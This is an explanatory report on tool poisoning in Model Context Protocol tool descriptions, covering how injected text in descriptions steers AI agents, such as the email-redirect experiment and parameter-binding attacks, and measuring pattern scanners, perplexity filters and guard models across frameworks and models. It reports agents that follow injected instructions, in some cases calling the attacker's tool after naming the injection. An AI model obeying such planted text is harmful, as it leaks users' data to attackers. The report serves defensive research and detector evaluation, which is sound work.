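# Detecting prompt injection in tool descriptions and auditing what an AI agent reads

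## How tool descriptions reach an agent and what a detector must decide

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that search the web, query a database, send an email or edit a file. The model chooses a tool by reading tool descriptions, in which each tool's provider explains what the tool does and when to use it. It does not normally see the tool's code. A dishonest provider can exploit this by adding instructions of its own to the description. Text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user is called prompt injection. Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool's description or in other text that describes the tool. Since 2025 researchers and security companies have built detectors for such text and measured how much of it the detectors catch.

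Much of this work concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents discover and call tools on separate servers. Anthropic proposed it, and other large AI providers have since adopted it. When its maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026, they counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

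### One harmless tool, from the server to the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Specification* (2025) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a chat program or a code editor. The host runs a client, which exchanges messages with a server, and the server supplies the tools.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification's page on tools, uses a weather lookup as its example. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list with one tool, `get_weather`, whose description is "Get current weather information for a location". The tool's entry also contains an input schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The only argument here is `location`, which has its own description, "City name or zip code".

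The client now has the text, but the host still has to put it into the model's runtime context, which is everything the model receives during a task, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, tool descriptions, tool results and memory. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, describes this last step. Anthropic's software builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any system prompt the developer has written, so the provider's words and the developer's words reach the model in one prompt.

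Suppose the user now asks about the weather in New York. The model selects `get_weather` and fills in the location. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request, and the server replies that it is 72°F and partly cloudy. The client adds this reply to the context, and the model writes its answer.

The server's text has entered the context in three places along the way. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, match each place to the stage of the task at which the text can affect the model:

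| Text from the server | In the weather example | When it can affect the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | "Get current weather information for a location" | While it plans which tool to call |
| Parameter description | "City name or zip code" | While it fills in the arguments |
| Tool result | Temperature and conditions in New York | While it works with the result |

Whoever controls the server writes all three. MCP doesn't restrict the length or content of a description, and Shaikh and Montaruli report that agent software copies it into the context word for word. A server can also supply text through less prominent routes such as files and ready-made prompts, and Model Context Protocol (2026) defines an optional field where the server's author can give models general guidance on using the server.

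### Harm without a call

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. In one experiment, the company's researchers gave the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, a tool for adding two numbers. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to read private files and pass the contents along in an extra argument, and the agent did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window did not show the full arguments, so the user could not see the key taken from those files.

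Their other experiment is more useful for designing detectors. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a malicious server with another bogus addition tool. They put a false rule about how the email tool worked in the addition tool's description. When the user asked for an email, the agent sent it to the attacker's address, even if the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the addition tool.

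This works because the model receives the descriptions from every connected server in a single context, so a sentence in one description can affect how the model uses any other tool. Language models also cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in other content, as the MCP maintainers acknowledge in a March 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Later in April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits described the same weakness under the name "line jumping". *Jumping the line* emphasizes that the client adds the descriptions to the context as soon as it connects to a server, whereas MCP's main safeguard, user consent, applies when the agent is about to call a tool. By then the poisoned text may already have influenced the model's plan, and the call awaiting approval may be to a trusted tool. Trail of Bits also doubted that users would notice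 the attack. Many let their coding agents run commands automatically, and people tend to consult an assistant about matters at the edge of their expertise, where they would struggle to spot a harmful addition to a command. Both companies recommended that clients watch for descriptions that change after approval.

### What the current specification tells clients to distrust

The MCP specification marks obligations MUST and recommendations SHOULD. The July 2026 revision contains one obligation that bears directly on trust in a tool's metadata: clients must treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are a small set of optional hints about a tool, such as whether it only reads data or may destroy some. The maintainers explain in their post that the rule exists because a server can label a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files.

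The warning on the Model Context Protocol page about tools mentions only annotations, which are a separate field from the description in a tool's entry. The overview of the previous revision, from November 2025, used a broader phrase, "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", and stated that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the changes in the July revision, which concern sessions, caching, authorization and data formats. None of them adds a check on the text of a description. The specification does recommend that clients log tool use and validate tool results before passing them to the model, and that a person be able to refuse any call.

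During the original review of annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a hint it cannot trust. The maintainers decided to leave that to each client, and a cautious client can ignore the hints. It cannot ignore descriptions in the same way, because without one the model has little idea what the tool is for. A client that distrusts a description must examine it, replace it or do without the tool.

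### Legitimate descriptions also give instructions

A detector cannot treat every description that gives the model orders as suspect, because good descriptions are full of orders. Anthropic advises developers to write a detailed account of what a tool does, when the model should use it and how it behaves. In Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the description of `execute_sql`, a tool for running database queries, includes a request that the model use `execute_sql_readonly` instead where possible. This is sound safety advice because the read-only tool is more restricted, but Invariant Labs' email attack took the same form, with text in one tool's description changing how the model used another.

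Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, studied 856 tools on 103 servers and concluded that a description both specifies the tool and acts as a prompt that shapes the model's decisions. They used official documentation and practitioners' advice to derive six components of a good description, including guidance on when and how to use the tool. A detector that reacted to commanding language would flag their worked example, a tool that helps a model reason in steps, because its description has a section headed "You should" with ten directions, among them to ignore irrelevant information and to keep going until satisfied.

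Developers also have a practical reason to write this way. Hasan and colleagues had a language model rewrite descriptions to include all six components, then ran agents on a standard set of tasks with both versions. The new descriptions raised the task success rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but they also increased the number of steps the agents took by 67.46%, and performance fell in 16.67% of cases. Because honest rewording can change agents' behaviour this much, a change in behaviour after a description changes is weak evidence of an attack.

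An attacker can poison a tool description without including any commands. *TRUSTDESC* (2026), which proposes a defence, distinguishes explicit poisoning, where the description contains malicious instructions, from implicit poisoning, where it contains no overt instruction but is worded so that the model prefers the attacker's tool over its competitors. The attacker may want the traffic, or the fees if the tool charges for use. An implicitly poisoned description can look much like ordinary advertising.

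A detector therefore has to decide whether a description steers the model towards something that the tool's function does not require and the user would not want. This is harder than checking whether the description contains an instruction. The wording alone may not be enough to decide, so some defences look at more than the description.

### What a checker can examine

The narrowest check is a single-tool detector, which examines each tool description separately. It can run before the agent starts work and needs no access to the user's data. But if the description of `get_weather` refers to an email tool, the detector cannot find out whether the agent has one or who operates it.

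Checking all the descriptions together can reveal risks that depend on the combination of tools. In their March 2026 post, the maintainers give the example of a tool that searches a user's emails, whose safety depends on what other tools the agent has. They cite what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. An agent with all three can leak data if an attacker controls a single piece of what it reads, and three legitimate tools from three different servers can create this combination. Checking the descriptions together also matters when an attacker splits one instruction among several tools.

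Other defences ignore the descriptions and check the agent's actions, meaning which tool it is about to call and with what arguments. The test cases in *Trust No Tool* (2026) involve tools that behave almost normally for most of a session and do harm only when the final call meets a hidden condition. A defender who reads only prompts or descriptions may miss that call. Checking actions is also difficult, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on the task. For example, sending a file to an unfamiliar address could be theft or exactly what the user asked for.

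The broadest check covers the complete runtime context: the user's request, the tool descriptions, the tool results and the agent's memory. With all of these, a reviewer can compare an action with what the user wanted and look for the text that may have prompted it. This requires storing and reading far more material, much of it private.

### Error rates and attack success

Published tests repeatedly use two measures: the false negative rate, which is the share of malicious items that a detector passes as safe, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that it flags as malicious. In an invented example, a single-tool detector checks 200 descriptions, of which 20 are malicious and 180 are harmless. It flags 15 of the malicious descriptions and 9 of the harmless ones. Its false negative rate is therefore 5/20, or 25%, and its false positive rate is 9/180, or 5%.

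Even with a false positive rate of only 5%, 9 of the 24 alarms in this example are false. The share of false alarms grows as attacks become rarer. If only one description in a thousand were malicious, the same detector would raise about 67 false alarms for every malicious description it caught.

The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It measures the agent's behaviour, so a tester can measure it without a detector. Suppose the tester runs an agent ten times with each of the 20 malicious descriptions, and the agent carries out the attack in 40 of the 200 runs. The attack success rate is 20%. The tester then adds the detector, which misses five of the 20 descriptions (a false negative rate of 25%), and removes every tool it flags. The new attack success rate depends on which five descriptions it missed. If those five were responsible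 for 30 of the 40 successful attacks, the rate over the same 200 attempts falls only to 15%. If the agent ignored those five in every run, the rate falls to zero.

More generally, when every malicious description gets the same number of runs and the agent never sees a flagged tool,

*attack success rate with the detector = false negative rate × attack success rate among the missed descriptions.*

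In the less fortunate case above this gives 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15.

Published figures show the same gap between the two measures. Shaikh and Montaruli applied a pattern scanner to 45 attack scenarios, and it missed 25 of them, a false negative rate of 56%. When they ran the scenarios against agents without the scanner, 22.9% of attacks succeeded overall, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 49.7% across the 18 models tested. The scanner's miss rate stays the same whichever model reads the text afterwards, so an operator cannot judge from that rate alone how much danger remains.

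Attack success rates from different studies are comparable only if the testers counted the same thing. Shaikh and Montaruli counted a run as a success if the agent issued the attacker's tool call, if it contacted the attacker's server, or if a secret verifiably arrived there. Verified theft made up 12.1% of the successes, so a study that counted only verified theft would have reported a rate of about 2.8% from the same runs. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found a more serious fault in their own earlier experiment. Their grading program could label a run "attack success" only if they had poisoned the tool's metadata. An agent that completed an authorized task could therefore count as harmless in a clean run and as compromised in a poisoned one. When they graded the behaviour alone, 58 cases that the program had labelled as attacks or attempted hijacks were authorized,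 harmless completions. Three verified transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorized forwarding remained.

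## A pattern scanner and twelve agent frameworks tested on 45 attack scenarios

Shaikh and Montaruli tested their pattern scanner and working agents on the same 45 scenarios, so their results can be used to compare a filter that reads descriptions before the model does with the model's own resistance to injection. They also compared agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. A framework passes tool descriptions from the MCP client to the model, so it is an obvious place to check them.

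### The experiment

The twelve frameworks include LangChain, CrewAI, Google ADK and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, and each has more than 500,000 downloads a month. One of the twelve is a baseline that uses OpenAI's plain programming interface with no framework around it. Over three days in July 2026, the researchers tested each framework with 18 models from nine providers on all 45 scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

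In every run, the agent could reach a legitimate MCP server and a malicious one. The legitimate server offered five tools for handling files and making web requests. The descriptions or other text of the malicious server's tools changed with the scenario. The researchers put a file containing a secret marker in the agent's workspace, gave the agent a harmless request and recorded what it did. A test server acted as the attacker's machine.

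A run counted as a successful attack if a program found the test server's address or the secret marker in any tool call the agent sent, or if the test server logged a request. A call that the model wrote but the framework never sent did not count.

Errors ended 237 runs, and the researchers skipped another 268 combinations, mostly because four frameworks did not support GPT-5.5. Of the remaining 9,215 attacks, 2,113 succeeded, or 22.9%. The evidence for these successes varied in strength:

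| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the attacker's tool call | 1,371 | 64.9% |
| The test server received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The test server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% |

The share of verified thefts is small partly because of the test design. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the first row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a canned reply. Nothing from these calls could reach the test server, but a real attacker running the malicious server would have received whatever the model put in the arguments. In another 290 runs, the agent read a planted file and sent nothing.

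An earlier benchmark of poisoned descriptions, *MCPTox* (2025), found an average attack success rate of 36.5%. It counted the calls models attempted, whether or not a tool ran, so the drop from 36.5% to 22.9% does not measure progress between the two years.

The results are stable. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate changed by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the combinations had the same outcome both times. They also read 1,259 transcripts by hand to check the automatic verdicts.

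### How the scanner works and what it missed

A regular expression is a pattern that a program can search for in text. For example, `[0-9]{5}` matches any five digits in a row. A longer expression could match the word "use" followed by something that looks like a tool's name. A scanner compares each tool description with a list of such patterns and flags it if one matches. This is fast, needs no language model and gives the same answer every time, and a developer can see which pattern caused an alarm. But the scanner matches characters rather than meaning, so it misses any instruction whose wording the patterns don't cover.

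Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner runs when an agent registers a tool. It looks for commands followed by a tool name or web address, text in two common encodings, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. They applied it to the 95 tool descriptions in their scenarios and to 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers. They counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

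| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Length over 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| All three together | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

Every detection came from the instruction patterns. The other two checks added only false alarms, and without them the false positive rate would have been 4.8%. A length limit is a particularly poor fit for tool descriptions, because developers who follow Anthropic's advice write long ones.

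Six of the nine false alarms concerned descriptions that direct the model to a related tool, as Google Cloud's `execute_sql` does.

In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the malicious text was not in a description. Shaikh and Montaruli classify these scenarios as tool result injection, multi-turn escalation, confused deputy and resource injection. In the others, the scanner had the text but no pattern matched it. Those scenarios involved direct description poisoning, schema-field poisoning, language-switch poisoning, conditional triggering, Unicode steganography, parameter binding and dynamic registration. The scanner missed no scenarios in the other classes tested, which include cross-tool reference, semantic shadowing and annotation injection. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that scanning makes the most direct attacks harder but is only a partial control.

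Some of the 25 misses were more dangerous than others. Parameter binding succeeded in 108 of 208 runs (51.9%), the highest rate of the 14 broad classes in the results. Language-switch poisoning, a narrower class, reached 66.0%. Invisible-character encoding succeeded in 0 of 209 runs, so missing it did no harm in these tests. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that current models do not decode text hidden this way. The 209 runs all appear to come from a single scenario, since one scenario makes 216 combinations. They are therefore strong evidence about that example but weaker evidence about the technique in general.

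### Two tests of Cisco's rules

Other researchers have tested the pattern rules in Cisco's MCP scanner, which are written in YARA, a pattern-matching language that malware analysts also use. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) applied the rules unmodified to 142 tool descriptions, taking the malicious ones from *MCPTox*. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete agent sessions with real MCP servers, many of which they had tampered with, and ran the rules on the servers' tool lists.

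| Test | Malicious items caught | Other items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli, own scanner | 20 of 45 scenarios (44.4%) | 9 of 125 descriptions (7.2%) |
| Mattsson and colleagues, Cisco's rules | 10 of 48 descriptions (20.8%) | 6 of 94 descriptions (6.4%) |
| King and colleagues, Cisco's rules | 116 of 731 sessions (15.9%) | 16.3% of 1,140 sessions |

The 16.3% is not comparable with the two figures above it, because the 1,140 sessions include some in which the researchers had tampered with the server but the attack had no effect. An alarm in such a session could be correct.

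King and colleagues give two reasons for the low detection rate. Cisco's rules match fixed phrases, and their own test descriptions contained the same demands in other words. The more fundamental reason is that 52 of their 82 malicious modifications changed only what the server did and not the descriptions, so no scanner that reads only descriptions could catch them. In Mattsson and colleagues' test, every malicious item was a poisoned description, and the rules still missed 38 of 48. Mattsson and colleagues attribute this to the rules' reliance on particular terms in a task where context matters more than single words.

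Shaikh and Montaruli's 44.4% is therefore the best of the three results, and they got it by testing their own scanner on scenarios they had assembled. An operator who installs a pattern scanner will probably get a lower result.

### Why two frameworks scored lower

Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found none that inspected tool descriptions on purpose. Some have features that resemble a defence, but these don't examine the wording that the model reads. Agno can ask the user to confirm a tool call, smolagents can run code in an isolated environment, and Pydantic AI checks that a tool's arguments have the right structure.

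The measurements are consistent with the code. Eight frameworks had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the plain OpenAI interface, with no framework, had a rate of 25.3%. On average, these frameworks did no better against the attacks than the plain interface. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) cites a similar result from a separate study of 60,112 safety evaluations, in which the software around the model explained 0.5% of the variation in results.

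Attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded only 16.6% of the time because it doesn't allow two tools with the same name. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so registration failed and the description never reached the model. This happened in 250 runs. Excluding those, 123 of 492 attacks succeeded (25.0%), about the same rate as for the other frameworks.

Its advantage might also be smaller in practice than in the experiment. Given duplicate tool names, five of the other frameworks either failed or dropped one of the two definitions. To keep the tests running, Shaikh and Montaruli merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious definition. In practice, those five frameworks might have shown the developer an error or dropped the malicious definition.

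Attacks succeeded least often against AG2, at 4.6%, and the test server received nothing from it in any run. The models still produced the malicious calls, but AG2's tool execution rarely completed the outgoing request. Of the 37 attacks that succeeded against AG2, 24 involved reading a planted file. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 as a hardened framework, because the same calls could get through if a developer connected the tools differently.

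At the other end, smolagents scored 34.4%. Its agents call tools by writing Python code, and it shows the model each tool as a Python object with the description as documentation. Shaikh and Montaruli think this format bypasses safety training based on conventional tool definitions.

The averages hide some differences between frameworks for individual models. The median gap between a model's lowest and highest rate across the eight frameworks and the baseline was 10.2 percentage points, or between four and five of the 45 scenarios. For Llama 4 Maverick, the gap was 36.5 points. A developer who has already chosen a model may still benefit from testing it in more than one framework.

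### Five rejected disclosures

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations before publication. The organizations rejected all five, and each placed the responsibility somewhere else.

The maintainers of MCP's software development kit responded to a report about descriptions that change after approval by saying that the host application protects users by reviewing tool calls, and that the attacker would control any change notification. LangChain's maintainers rejected a report about unvalidated tool data because they expect the library to pass on information exactly as the MCP server supplies it. They rejected a second report, about missing checks on tool inputs, saying the software was working as intended.

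The report sent to Microsoft was about AutoGen, a separate project from the AG2 version in the experiment. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already need to control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. Haystack's developer, deepset, likewise expects users to vet a server as they would any other outside service, though it agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

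The scanner results give some support to LangChain's position, because a library that blocked every flagged description would have disabled 9 of 125 harmless tools. But the library could warn the developer without blocking anything. The software kit maintainers' answer is weaker, because in Invariant Labs' email experiment the call to review was to a trusted tool and only the recipient was wrong. Microsoft and deepset are right that a user who installs a malicious server has already made a mistake. But people install MCP servers as packages from public registries, and the email experiment shows that one such mistake can also compromise how an agent uses trusted tools.

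### Differences between models

The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of framework:

| Provider | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 0.4%, Opus 4.8 1.5%, Sonnet 5 1.9%, Haiku 4.5 12.5%, Sonnet 4.5 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1 3.6%, V3.2 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 12.4%, GPT-OSS-120B 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2 21.6%, Ministral 3 14B 34.3%, Large 3 43.7% |
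| Zhipu | GLM-5 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout 28.1%, Llama 4 Maverick 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro 49.7% |

Model size and age don't explain the pattern. Anthropic's newer models resisted much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than both its predecessor and its smaller sibling. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each provider invested in alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves, though differences in how models process text and long contexts may also contribute.

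A model can have a low rate without recognizing the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 often did recognize it. It resisted in 522 runs and explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description. The reason for the low rates of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 is less clear. A model that rarely manages to use tools would also have a low rate, and Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed the same tasks without poisoning.

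In four of its ten failed runs, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the call the attacker wanted. A monitor that treated the model's warning as proof that it had resisted the attack would have missed these four failures.

### Training compared with scanning

These results could suggest that a good model makes scanning unnecessary. By a rough calculation, replacing Nova Pro with Claude Fable 5 would reduce successful attacks far more than adding the scanner. If the scenarios the scanner misses succeed as often as the 20 it catches, removing those 20 from the 45 would lower Nova Pro's attack success rate from 49.7% to about 28%, and Fable 5's from 0.4% to about 0.2%. The true figures could be higher or lower, because the missed scenarios include some of the most successful and one that never worked.

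Tests of other kinds of prompt injection also suggest that training affects how well models resist attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and correlated only weakly with the models' general capability. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses in training. GPT-5.6, which was trained against it, was more robust than earlier OpenAI models in every evaluation. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, however, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, compared with 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

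These studies placed the malicious text in material such as emails, files and web pages, so their results may not apply to tool descriptions. *MCPTox* reports that attack texts from an older benchmark of tool results were too weak to test tool poisoning properly when moved into tool descriptions.

One reason to keep some form of detection is that many models in use comply with injected instructions. Ten of the 18 models in Shaikh and Montaruli's study had attack success rates above 20%, including open-weight models that organizations can run on their own machines. A scanner helps most when an operator cannot switch from a vulnerable model. With a resistant model, it adds little protection in these scenarios but raises just as many false alarms.

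The other reason is that a low rate on fixed scenarios may not last. Shaikh and Montaruli drew their scenarios from published techniques, and they acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much results can change with a different test. On a fixed set of attacks from public competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 6.5% of the time against Fable 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic also used an attacker program trained on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5 and in 31 against Fable 5.1, but in only seven against Sonnet 5, which had the higher attack success rate in Shaikh and Montaruli's study.

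Anthropic says these conditions deliberately favor the attacker, since real attackers don't know the target in advance and risk discovery with each attempt. Even so, how models rank against known attacks is a poor predictor of how they will fare against an attacker who adapts.

Pattern scanners are especially vulnerable to such an attacker, who can test a description against public rules before publishing it. More flexible detectors, such as guard models that classify text before an agent acts on it, can still help protect a strong model. When Anthropic turned on detectors that inspect tool results, the number of coding scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 31 to 20 for Fable 5 and from 31 to 18 for Fable 5.1.

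Some weaknesses remain even with better training and better reading of tool descriptions. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examines a related technology that lets web pages offer tools to an agent. When the attack relied on how a tool was described, its success rate varied widely by model. In one condition it was 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 35% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the attack exploited the way pages register tools, the three models called the malicious tool in an average of 94% of runs in one condition and in every run in another.

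## Entropy checks, guard models and classifiers that read one description

A pattern scanner detects only the wordings its developers foresaw. To avoid this limit, some single-tool detectors instead measure how unusual a description is, on the theory that injected text differs statistically from legitimate documentation. Others use a language model to decide whether the description contains an injection.

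### Entropy and perplexity

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable the characters of a text are to someone who knows only how often each one occurs. If the character *x* makes up a share *p(x)* of the text, the entropy in bits per character is

*H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)*,

where the sum runs over all the different characters. One letter repeated over and over has an entropy of 0, and four letters in equal numbers have an entropy of 2 bits. The weather tool's description, "Get current weather information for a location", contains 46 characters, 16 of them different, and has an entropy of about 3.7 bits. Base64, a common way of encoding data as text, uses 64 characters, so a long base64 passage can come close to 6 bits.

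Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the characters. Sorting those 46 characters alphabetically would make the text unreadable but leave its entropy at 3.7 bits.

Perplexity does depend on order. A language model processes a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*,

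*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)*.

Suppose a model assigns the three words "Get current weather" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty per word is the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. Three tokens of a random identifier, each with a probability of 1/1,000, would have a perplexity of 1,000.

A filter based on either measure flags a description whose value crosses a threshold. This can catch encoded text and the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. But neither measure captures what a sentence asks for, so the filter misses malicious instructions written in fluent English. An instruction to send a file to a stranger uses much the same letters and phrasing as one to send it to a colleague.

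Honest descriptions can set off the same filters, because many contain identifiers, web addresses or code samples. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. Averaging over the whole text can also hide a short strange passage. For example, adding a five-token identifier with a perplexity of 10,000 to a 50-token description with a perplexity of 10 raises the overall perplexity to only about 19. A filter can compute perplexity over short windows instead, but it will then react to a harmless identifier as strongly as to a malicious string.

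Entropy thresholds from other fields don't carry over well. Analysts use entropy to find packed programs, whose contents are compressed or encrypted, and *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) gives the usual threshold as 7 bits out of a possible 8 per byte. *The Double Life of Code World Models* (2025) flags source code with an entropy below 3 or above 6 bits. A description written entirely in base64 would pass both upper limits. Lowering those limits enough to catch it would bring them closer to the entropy of harmless descriptions that contain code.

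Some evidence on false alarms comes from scanners for agent skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *SkillGate* (2026) wrongly flagged 17 of 1,500 harmless skill files, about 13 of them because of base64 text in code examples and documentation. *SkillsMetric* (2026), whose scanner uses entropy among other statistics, flagged 1.75% of 138,133 public skill files. On inspection, most of the highest-scoring files turned out to be legitimate security tools.

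The published evidence on tool descriptions concerns perplexity, not character entropy. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* tested perplexity filters on emails and found that they worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text. *ToolTweak* (2025) studied descriptions worded to make an agent prefer one tool over its competitors. The manipulated descriptions had slightly lower perplexity than the originals on average, as measured with GPT-2, an older language model. The two distributions overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them.

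The manipulated descriptions in *ToolTweak* were also much longer than the originals, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. But they are a weak basis for a detector because legitimate descriptions are often long too.

### How the other detectors reach a verdict

PromptGuard, from Meta, is a widely used guard model. Its developers trained a small language model on texts labelled safe or malicious. The model splits a new description into tokens and computes a score between 0 and 1. A score above a threshold, often 0.5, counts as an alarm. PromptGuard handles 512 tokens at a time, so Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, followed Meta's advice to split longer texts into segments and used the highest score. An operator can lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but this also causes more false alarms.

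DataSentinel uses known-answer detection. It gives a detection model a task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret string, and places the untrusted description alongside it. The description passes if the secret string appears in the output. If the string is missing, DataSentinel raises an alarm, on the assumption that something in the description overrode the task. Its developers trained the detection model against a simulated attacker that kept adapting.

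This method depends on the injection affecting the secret-string task. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, the poisoned description contained a false rule about sending email. A model asked only to repeat a string has no email to send, so it could read such a rule and still give the right answer.

PromptArmor prompts an existing reasoning model, without further training, to find any injected instructions in a text, then removes them before the agent reads it. A zero-shot classifier is simpler. The developer asks a general-purpose model whether a description contains a prompt injection and accepts its answer. "Zero-shot" means the model gets no worked examples or special training for the task.

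Both PromptArmor and the zero-shot classifier leave the model to decide what counts as an injection, which is difficult when benign tool descriptions also contain instructions.

### The 503-tool test

Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, tested these methods on tool descriptions. They assembled 503 tools from public code repositories and existing benchmarks to evaluate their own method, which compares a tool's description with its code. They left 126 tools unchanged and poisoned the descriptions of the other 377 with malicious instructions from earlier collections, including *MCPTox*. Some instructions went directly into the description, and others followed a phrase announcing a change of task. Every tool's code stayed harmless.

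The detectors in the table received only the descriptions. Song and colleagues tested both the large and the small published DataSentinel models. They scored PromptArmor only on whether it reported an injection, not on how well it removed the injected text. The zero-shot classifier used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

| Detector | Poisoned tools missed | Harmless tools flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
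| Perplexity filter | 377 of 377 (100%) | 0 of 63 (0%) | 14.3% |
| DataSentinel, large | 283 of 377 (75.1%) | 1 of 126 (0.8%) | 43.5% |
| DataSentinel, small | 246 of 377 (65.3%) | 18 of 126 (14.3%) | 47.5% |
| PromptArmor | 229 of 377 (60.7%) | 2 of 126 (1.6%) | 54.1% |
| Zero-shot classifier | 0 of 377 (0%) | 115 of 126 (91.3%) | 77.1% |

The perplexity filter has only 63 harmless tools in its row because Song and colleagues used the other 63 to set its threshold, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. One percent of 63 is less than one description, so the threshold had to be about as high as the highest perplexity in that sample. Song and colleagues call this setting overly conservative, and a lower threshold might have caught some injections. But they also note that the injected text was mostly fluent English, and the overlap in *ToolTweak* suggests that a lower threshold would soon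 have flagged harmless descriptions too.

The zero-shot classifier flagged every poisoned tool, but it also flagged 115 of the 126 harmless ones. PromptArmor raised few false alarms but missed most of the attacks. Both methods prompt a general-purpose model to look for injections, yet they made opposite errors. A developer who writes such a prompt therefore can't assume that results from another prompt or model apply, and has to measure both false alarms and missed attacks.

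Song and colleagues think DataSentinel failed because poisoned descriptions look like ordinary usage instructions and do not openly override the secret-string task. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, since their method also reads the code. PromptArmor and DataSentinel were designed for other kinds of text, and these results don't show how well they perform on those.

### Why accuracy misleads

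The zero-shot classifier has the highest accuracy in the table, at 77.1%, but this is only slightly better than flagging every tool without reading it. That would be right 75.0% of the time, because 377 of the 503 tools are poisoned. The whole difference comes from the 11 harmless tools the classifier passed.

Balanced accuracy is a fairer summary. It averages the share of poisoned tools caught and the share of harmless tools passed, so a program that gives the same answer every time scores 50%, whatever the mix of tools. The zero-shot classifier drops from first place to fourth on this measure. PromptArmor scores 68.8%, the large DataSentinel 62.1%, the small one 60.2%, the zero-shot classifier 54.4% and the perplexity filter 50.0%.

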